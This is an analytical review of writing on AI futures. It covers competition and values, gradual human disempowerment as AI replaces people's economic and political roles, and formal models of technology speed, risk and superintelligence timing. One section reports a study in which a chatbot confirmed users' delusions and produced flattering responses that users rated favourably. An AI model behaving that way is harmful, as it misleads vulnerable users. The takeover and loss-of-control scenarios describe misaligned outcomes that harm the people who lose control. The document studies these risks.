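Competitors might waste resources in a race that all of them would rather avoid, such as an arms race or a rush to colonise space in which everyone burns fuel to arrive first. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this problem because all parties would gain from an agreement, and better technology may help them make promises that others can trust. He thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does not distinguish this problem clearly enough from a harder one, where good values are themselves a handicap and the winners do not want to stop.

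According to one simple argument, good values are no handicap in competition. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip-maker can do everything the paperclip-maker does, including gathering resources just as ruthlessly, and differ only in how they use those resources at the end. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

Groups that can delay spending on what they value have an advantage in competing for wealth. In a hypothetical case, two groups begin with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its earnings on things it values and so grows by 4%. After 100 years the second group has 28% of the total, and after 500 years less than 1%. If it had also reinvested everything, it would still have half, and could spend it all on what it values once there was nothing left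 to compete for. But a group that wants to relieve suffering now can't wait 500 years without giving up much of what it cares about.

Some agents' values also keep them from using the winning strategy. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve exploiting others, which a good agent counts as a loss in itself. Good agents may also have to protect fragile human bodies, or spend time checking whether they are making a moral mistake while a less thoughtful rival moves ahead.

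Carlsmith's extreme case is a rival he calls a locust, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip-maker wouldn't do that because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, so it has a reason to agree to a slower race. The locust has no such reason, because it wants to burn the galaxy.

Carlsmith concedes that this example is slightly unfair, since he can choose the good agent's opponent from every possible set of values, and real competition will produce only some of them. Strength also depends on the environment, as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. And if defending a galaxy is much easier than attacking one, slower groups can keep what they have. A commenter on the transcript put the chance that defense is that much easier at about 80%, and estimated that doing nothing about locusts would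 therefore lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people talk about war in space.

He is also unsure that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and if consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, there would be a lot of it. He compares such a world to wild nature, whose value people already disagree about. Still, he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be terrible, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

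The obvious remedy is to stop such agents from arising or gaining power, but anyone who can block every dangerous competitor can also block peaceful change, and may turn out to be incompetent or a tyrant. Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition. When a listener remarked that liberal democracies already place targeted limits on capitalism, Carlsmith said his view wasn't far from that. His argument supports steering, though of a familiar kind, and it rests mainly on possibilities to which nobody can yet assign reliable odds.

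### Competition as the source of human values

Evolution offers a more hopeful view, because competition produced human values. Plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. As a species becomes more common, other species gain more by evolving to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage and allows different ways of life to persist.

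Kindness may have a similar origin. Groups whose members help one another tend to outcompete other groups, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Human societies later turned these feelings into ideals such as honour, charity and justice, which make it easier for strangers to cooperate. If so, love and fairness arose because they helped people compete, and competition among many AI systems might produce values that people would recognise. Such systems might even cooperate better than people do, because they could perhaps inspect one another's thoughts, and they could send copies of themselves on distant tasks instead of relying on an ambitious general, as a pharaoh had to.

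However, cooperation evolves only when the parties have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and can gain from working together. If one AI system becomes stronger than all the others combined, it no longer needs their goodwill. Moral rules may also exist partly because reasoning ability is limited. "Don't steal" is a useful rule for creatures who can't work out in each case whether a theft would benefit them, and an AI system that could work it out might not need the rule.

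Evolved cooperation is good evidence that competition need not destroy everything of value, but it offers people much less protection, because it mostly benefits those who can return a favour or punish an injury. Humans have evolved a great deal of kindness, yet they keep billions of chickens in misery. AI systems could deal fairly with one another and still treat people the way humans treat chickens, if people had nothing the systems needed.

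### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people's contributions. As AI replaces those contributions, people slowly lose influence over all three, which the paper calls gradual disempowerment. People as a whole may lose control even while each AI system does more or less what its users ask, without any rebellion by AI systems or sudden leap in their abilities.

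Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. Consumers can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to be paid, and consumers have money mainly because they do useful work themselves. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people, they may have no other work to move to. Firms that insist on human oversight will lose to firms that don't, and young people will have less reason to spend years learning a skill that a machine may soon have.

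In the mild version of this outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people would live on investments or government payments and might be richer than today, but a shrinking part of the economy would respond to what they want. In the severe version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until even basic goods became hard to afford. The welfare theorem doesn't rule this out, because an outcome can be efficient even if people who own nothing and whose labour is worthless can't buy what they need to live.

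States have also relied on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, so rulers had reason to educate them and often to give them political rights. A government that lives off oil revenue depends less on its citizens, and can buy the loyalty of a few powerful groups and ignore the rest. AI could put many more governments in this position by becoming their main source of tax revenue. It could also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue while AI systems draft laws, advise politicians and predict protests.

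Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and habits that compete to spread. Some harm the people who hold them, but until now an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can create and share ideas among themselves, an ideology hostile to people could survive without human followers. AI could also test variations on an idea far faster than societies learn to resist the harmful ones. Their early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Companies trained later models on text that included users' accounts of Sydney, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

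These changes could reinforce one another. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and distribute the money. But citizens who live on state payments have less influence over the state than citizens whose taxes fund it, so the payments that make up for lost wages also weaken people politically. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

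Each step of the argument is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how strong each effect is. Governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them, and partly because of conviction, habit and law. It is hard to know how long those other reasons would last by themselves, because every modern state has needed its people. The oil states are the nearest comparison, but they differ from other countries in many ways besides oil.

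### Would owners, voters and leaders let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to the paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to their owners, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from other copies may push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments can tax what remains. A few people would then probably become immensely powerful. The essay's author guesses that, if researchers have solved technical alignment, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

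If this objection is right, different people lose, but the default is little better for most people. The objection also depends on owners keeping control of what they own. In a reply to the essay, Kulveit noted that property depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that officials can collect money in someone's name without giving them much say over it. For example, Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has the real power over taxes that its predecessors once gave him. Another reply pointed out that people who lose their savings can recover if they can still earn a wage, but people who live entirely on their savings cannot.

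David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave a similar example in an interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new source of wealth. Owning the old assets, then, doesn't guarantee a share in the new ones. Kings are a weaker precedent for a quiet loss of power. As a commenter on the essay objected, Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British kings gave way partly because they had noticed what happened to kings who didn't.

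People might be able to protect themselves as voters even if they can't as owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, answers the fear of disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit describes this as a familiar move. When people hear that the economy may stop serving them, they answer that the state will redistribute income. When they hear that the state may stop serving them, they appeal to democratic culture, and when they hear that culture may drift, they look to governments or markets for help. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three institutions would be losing their need for people at the same time. This is a fair objection to treating them separately, but it doesn't show that all three must fail, because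 institutions that start out serving people can also help one another continue to do so.

The essay is most sceptical that the people at the top would lose power. It argues that a few dozen politicians and executives control the leading countries and AI companies, and that they are few enough to reach an agreement. If alignment works, they will also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they are about to lose everything. Kulveit doubts that such people control their institutions as fully as this assumes. An AI system that faithfully serves a government department may serve the department's interests and leave the minister to approve its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. Other replies add that leaders may fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, or may accept a century of wealth and power in return for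 letting AI take over afterwards.

They also disagree about culture. The essay's author expects people with money to keep deciding which ideas succeed, because people harmed by AI content will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want in the first place, and gives the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that influence one of the world's richest men. This is another gap in the welfare theorem, which treats people's wants as fixed before trade begins. But money may matter less here than either side assumes. A commenter suggested that if a small budget is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, groups that favour human control could compete successfully with 1% of the spending.

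The essay also considers the objection that handing decisions to AI may not be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent and aligned AI might serve them better than they serve themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment, which it defines as losing meaningful influence together with every realistic means of regaining it. It notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Kulveit replies to the objection that powerful companies and governments will build the most capable systems, and that by then weaker AI may already have changed what those institutions want. So aligned AI will work for ordinary people only if they still have some power over its makers. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone deciding to hand over control, so whether a deliberate handover could be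 wise is a separate question.

Finally, the essay suggests waiting to address gradual problems, because people will have time to understand them and better AI to help solve them, whereas a coup or a sudden takeover may leave no second chance. This is a good reason to work on sudden dangers first, but a less convincing reason to leave gradual ones alone, because the early stages could look like prosperity while people lose the means to respond. To detect this, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and whether people can still understand new laws. They also recommend taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because any country or company that evades them gains an advantage. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

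The essayist also tried to construct the strongest case for the paper, and found it more convincing than expected. In that version, AI systems don't seek power but serve people imperfectly. Companies sell assistants that flatter their users, because truthful ones lose customers, and people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are already doing. Eventually more than 99% of what the AI produces goes to purposes that no human values. The essayist still thought such large changes were unlikely. Part of the dispute is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit thinks the danger remains if AI does roughly what its developer wants, but agrees that it would disappear if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection.

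### The missing resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes things worse but none that holds the process back. In both, he thinks, society slides towards catastrophe with almost no opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them and then organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI, and he expects skilled professionals to organise more effectively than earlier displaced workers did.

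He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be global and uniform. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and market regulation, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of companies, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Early choices can also have lasting effects that nobody could predict from the technology alone. An 1846 Act of Parliament set the width of Britain's railway track, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped spread the same width in the United States. Decisions about who may download AI models, or what companies train them to refuse, could have similarly lasting effects.

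The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do address why people wouldn't notice and resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, while AI would help states suppress unrest. They also say that variation between countries might not help, because competition would favour those that gave up the most human control. But Jedlička is right that they say little about when resistance succeeds. His own examples don't settle that question either, since he acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct effect, and mechanisation went ahead.

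His alternative is not a good default either. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a violent break in society, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. If people resist, the future becomes harder to predict, and some of the possible outcomes are better than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Those outcomes depend on people mobilising to steer events.

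### Disempowerment in real conversations

Nearly all of this argument concerns the future. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a related problem in the present, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

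They studied what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that they believe false things about their situation, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill or taking advice doesn't count unless it has one of those three effects. For example, someone who relies on satellite navigation isn't disempowered just because they can no longer steer by the stars.

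A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured whether a conversation could plausibly lead to such an effect. A small AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message the chatbot had written.

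| Type of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a user's delusion of persecution | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral verdicts | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

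The most common severe problem appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

In the worst cases, the chatbot told users that they were prophets or that strangers were spying on them, often in capital letters. Usually the user proposed the delusion, the chatbot agreed, and the user built on the answer. Some people then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them showed no regret. Others had the chatbot write every word of their messages to a partner, sent them, and later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

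The rates could be wrong in either direction. Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it so, and some never realise that anything went wrong. But very rare events are easy to overcount. If the classifier wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. In tests, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that standard counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement. The sample also covers only one week and one company's consumer product, and the rates are reported without comparison to how often friends, horoscopes or bad therapists have the same effect.

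The study doesn't test whether people as a whole are losing power. Whether a person is deluded doesn't determine whether their society serves them well. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be linked through work, though they haven't measured this. If people who rely heavily on AI outcompete those who don't, more of what society produces may express values that nobody quite holds.

The paper also found that, in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Such conversations also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. A company that trains its chatbot to win approval, or competes for customers who choose by it, therefore has some incentive to supply the flattery. Because users want it at that moment, a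 market that works as intended would keep providing it.

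## What formal models of growth, risk and timing show

Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to ask how fast technology should advance. Slowing down gives people more time to prepare but leaves them exposed to existing dangers for longer. The best-known model favouring speed is in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises the risk of existential catastrophe "is typically positive and may easily be high".

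### How risk adds up

All these models start from a hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a year for 100 years adds up to 1, but the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 63%, because each year's hazard applies only if the world has survived until then. If the world gets through the same stage in 50 years, the total hazard falls to 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe to about 39%.

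Speed helps in this example because the danger comes from remaining at one level of technology. This is called state risk. A standoff between nuclear powers is a typical case, since every year brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology, such as switching on an AI system whose effects nobody can predict.

Suppose that leaving the dangerous stage also carries a fixed transition risk of 10%. The total risk is then about 67% for the slow world and 45% for the fast one. Even faster growth would reduce the total, but never below 10%, because the world has to make the transition at any speed. The example assumes that the next stage is safe and that moving faster doesn't make the transition more dangerous. The models differ mainly in those two assumptions.

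### Why speed can reduce state risk

The equations here follow the December 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. Cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the chance that civilisation never suffers a catastrophe is e<sup>−X</sup>. The same sum can run over years or over levels of technology:

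X = ∫ δ(A<sub>t</sub>) dt = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

In the second form, doubling the speed at a given level halves the risk that builds up there. The world passes through every level at any speed, so speeding up all technologies together can only lower X or leave it unchanged. If the next technologies are more dangerous, speeding up makes the hazard rate rise sooner, which may look reckless at the time, but the world also leaves those dangerous levels sooner.

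If progress stops, the yearly risk of catastrophe stays above zero, and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would face the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

The argument for speed doesn't show that the future will be safe, and it applies only if humanity is in what the literature calls a time of perils, a dangerous period that ends. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary burst of speed doesn't change that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons to think the period might end. Technology can protect people directly, as vaccines do against plagues, and it makes societies richer and so willing to pay more for safety.

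### Why a richer society would buy more safety

To study the effect of wealth, they add a planner who chooses how much consumption to give up:

C = A × x  and  δ = δ̄ × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

A now also measures the most that society could consume, C is what it actually consumes, and x is the fraction of A that it consumes. When x is 1, society does nothing for safety. A lower x represents spending on protection or bans on dangerous products. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the hazard. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same. Because β is larger than α, the hazard would fall if society held its consumption steady and put all further growth into safety.

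The planner maximises the expected wellbeing that people get from consumption, and may care little about the distant future. The outcome depends mostly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. A rich society then gains little from consuming more but would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so it gives up more and more consumption for safety. The hazard rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop. When γ is 1 or less, even the planner's best policy doesn't reduce the hazard fast enough, and catastrophe is certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several empirical studies in support of a value above 1.

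In their simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around the middle of the century. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8% a year because the planner gives up the rest of the growth for safety. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%.

If all technology in the model suddenly leapt ahead by ten years, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world would skip ten years of hazard at slightly over 0.1% a year. The planner's safety policy has a far larger effect. If the planner kept x at 1 forever, the hazard would keep growing with technology and the chance of survival would be zero, so the whole 65% chance of survival in the model depends on that policy.

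The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the model. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he thought it wrongly treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this criticism doesn't apply to their newer model, in which technology itself raises the hazard. But in the simulation, the planner does nothing for safety until the hazard peaks, decades from now. They call this potentially unappealing and show that small changes to the formula remove it without altering the long-run result.

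### What happens if policy doesn't keep up

The planner also has to respond to technology as it arrives. In slides presented in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a case where safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology grows. The hazard is A divided by (1 + t)<sup>2</sup>, where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows like (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup>, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because safety measures don't speed up with technology. If Parekh is right that governments are mostly debating and waiting while AI advances, there is reason to think this case is closer to reality than the one with a planner.

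The result also covers only balanced acceleration, in which protective and dangerous technologies speed up together, so it doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research would. This approach, called differential technology development, is a form of steering.

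Commentators have nevertheless used the paper to argue against caution in general. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* presented it alongside the conclusion that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", although the newsletter also accepted a need for targeted regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model is by making regulation severe sooner. They add that their paper does not support Andreessen's manifesto if it means that society should never give up much consumption for safety.

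In the model, slowing technology in general reduces cumulative state risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of reaching a richer and more cautious society sooner. People who want a general slowdown therefore have to show that policy would fail this way. Pessimists about AI usually have transition risk in mind, though, and the model's case for speed is much weaker for that kind of risk.

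### When the danger lies in the step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model transition risk with a hazard that depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, running two experiments at once is as dangerous as running them one after the other, so speed has no direct effect on total risk. If ζ is above 1, running them at once is more dangerous, and without a policy response, faster progress increases total risk. With ζ at 2, for example, doubling the speed doubles the total risk incurred in moving from one level of technology to the next.

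A good planner can make acceleration safer even here. With the simulation's values of β and γ, a brief acceleration lowers risk if ζ is below 5, whereas without policy ζ would have to be below 1. The limit is higher partly because a single safety measure may cover several experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in the area, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the saving from shared measures. The higher limit also applies only after society has started spending on safety, which hasn't happened yet in their simulation, so today's limit would still be 1.

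The 2025 version combines both kinds of risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes that version's result for the case where faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. In that case, growth can be too fast for safety, but the safest rate is still positive if the world faces any state risk. The newsletter concludes that people cannot wait for risk to go away and have to outrun it. That doesn't follow, because a positive growth rate can be much lower than the present one.

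An invented example shows how much the size of the existing danger matters. Suppose reaching safety takes 100 years at the present speed, and the steps along the way carry a total hazard of 0.1, which doubles whenever the speed doubles.

| Existing hazard per year | Total risk at present speed | Safest speed | Total risk at safest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 3.2 times the present | 47% |
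| 0.1% | 18% | The present speed | 18% |
| 0.01% | 10% | About a third of the present | 6% |

The safest speed is above zero in every row, but depending on the row, reaching it would require acceleration, no change or a large slowdown. Choosing between these requires knowing the yearly risk from everything that already exists and how much hurrying adds to the danger of new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the simulation's 0.1% from a 2007 review of climate economics, and nobody can check such a number against experience.

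### How much protection a delay buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies the same distinction to a single AI company. His scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts at virtually everything. If development proceeds at full speed in his scenario, this period lasts 18 months and there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Half the hazard comes from operating the current model and half from building stronger ones. Gan takes most of his inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

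Slowing down adds months of operating risk and leaves the risk of building stronger models unchanged, so it helps only if the company uses the time to learn how to make its systems safer. In Gan's main plan, the company devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The risk falls from 75% to 8%, even when safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan's central estimate. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and get nothing for the first two and a half years.

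If safety research achieves nothing, several of the rules Gan studies make catastrophe more likely. One guarantees minimum shares of computing power to customers and safety research, which slows development and so keeps dangerous models in operation longer. His results therefore depend on how much protection a month of research provides, and he stresses that nobody has measured this. The 75% figure is also a judgement. Still, the model shows a weakness in arguments for delay that rely on time alone, much as the planner does in arguments for speed.

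### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the disease soon will. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which suggests that people could stay safe by declining to play. About 170,000 people die every day, most from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might find cures.

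Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He leaves future generations and questions such as whether digital minds have moral status for later work. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. When the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

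That limit depends heavily on the inputs. In Bostrom's general formula, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (q<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub>)/(q<sub>1</sub>m<sub>0</sub>), where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the quality of life before and after. Adding a discount rate to both death rates gives less weight to later years of life. The table uses 3%, which Bostrom calls a medium rate.

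| Life expectancy after success | Quality of life | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Unchanged | None | 97% |
| 1,400 years | Unchanged | 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 years | Doubled | 3% | 72% |
| 60 years | Unchanged | None | 33% |
| 60 years | Doubled | None | 67% |

So the 97% depends on a very large gain in lifespan and on valuing the thirteenth century of a life as highly as the coming decade. But few people would accept even the lowest figure in the table for a new medicine, let alone for a technology that could kill everyone.

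People can also wait until superintelligence is safer. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, each year of delay reduces the average person's chance of living to see the launch by about 2.5%. If a year of safety work cuts the danger from 20% to 15%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 85%, a gain of about 6%, so waiting is worthwhile. If it cuts the danger from 5% to 4%, the gain is only about 1%, which is less than the loss from waiting. Waiting is also not worthwhile when a danger of 50% falls by only a hundredth of itself each year, because that progress is too slow to justify the deaths in the meantime. This is why Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. The longest delays occur at intermediate rates of progress, and most of those last less than ten years.

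Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before the technology exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work, so he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown. In this version, the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, usually for some months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the early stage to reach the productive period sooner.

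Someone has to choose to pause and use the pause well. In a further version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best policy is then to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing. Bostrom points out that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, so his advice to move fast assumes that they can also stop.

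Medical progress from other sources would change the best time to launch superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without it, a 50-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years does now. Most people could then expect to live to see a much safer launch. Old, sick and poor people generally gain from an earlier launch, while young and comfortable people lose less by waiting. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier.

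Bostrom does not make a policy recommendation from this. He writes that nobody controls the date and that trying to impose a pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or require a powerful enforcement apparatus. A pause could also come too early and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. He lists more than a dozen such harms without estimating how likely they are.

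### What the critics reject

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent and notes that in some of Bostrom's cases, launching superintelligence immediately comes out best even at a 95% risk of disaster. Bostrom's paper counts people's lifespan and wellbeing but leaves out most of what they want, including a future for people not yet born. Häggström thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. He suspects that the restriction to living people gives Bostrom an excuse to disown conclusions that others will take as advice.

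Readers made similar objections in an online discussion of the paper, and Bostrom replied to some of them. He wrote that he would not endorse the focus on living people as a complete moral view, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. He thinks it useful to work out what each part implies, as he did in earlier papers for the view that counts all future people. He added that voters and governments generally give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. A critic answered that societies do plan decades ahead on climate change and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that they spend much less on these than on amenities for people alive today.

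Both of them may be right about how governments behave, but the critic's argument requires only a modest concern for the future. One reader reran the simplest version of the model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations, and judged the results very sensitive to the change. The arithmetic supports this, since each year of delay reduces life expectancy by at most about 2.5%, and people willing to give up 10% would therefore accept at least four more years of waiting. Many of the delays in Bostrom's models are shorter than four years.

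Another reader noticed that Bostrom treats the probability of doom as the share of the population that dies. The simplest model would then justify killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40. Bostrom has a version in which additional years gradually lose value, but at the rate he uses, the limit would fall only from 97% to about 93%. The example suggests that the problem is adding up years of life across people, whatever one thinks about future generations.

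Other critics pointed out that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although a badly controlled superintelligence, or one loyal to a cruel ruler, could bring about something worse. Some objected that the model doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, and so makes the choice look starker than it is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving people's bodies for later revival, would make it better to wait longer.

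The choice of whom to count matters more than any other input. Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays could in theory be best if all possible future people count and the delay lowers existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also care about the long run but favour speed, for reasons unrelated to ageing, which their model leaves out. In their slides, they note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, because acceleration may raise the hazard for people alive now. Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion about people alive now because he counts death from old age among the hazards.

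### When several developers race

These models give the decision to a single planner, company or population. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can move faster by taking less care, but this raises the chance of a disaster that would harm every team. In the model, all the teams can become less careful when there are more competitors and, more surprisingly, when they have more information about one another.

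A simpler, invented race shows why. Two equally skilled teams each value winning at 100, a rival's victory at 20 and a disaster at 0. A careful winner has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a careless winner has an 11% chance. If both teams are careful, each has an even chance of winning and an expected value of about 59. If only one team is careless, it is sure to win and its expected value is 89. If both are careless, each again has an even chance of winning, but the expected value falls to about 53. Each team therefore does better by being careless whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed careful.

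With five careful teams, each can expect only about 36, so the reward for being the only careless one rises from 30 to 53. The temptation to be careless also depends on how close the teams believe the race is. A team that knows it is far ahead will win anyway and has every reason to be careful, while one that learns its rivals are level with it knows that taking risks could decide the result. The temptation depends, too, on how much the teams dislike losing. If each valued a rival's victory as highly as its own, no team would gain anything by taking risks.

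*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same trap among AI companies, which all end up spending less on safety than they would like while their relative positions hardly change. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examined whether people choose unsafe development mainly because of the level of risk, their attitude to risk or their position in the race, and found that the main cause was falling behind. An idealised experiment can't show how executives or governments would act, but the result fits the idea that seeing a rival ahead makes people less careful.

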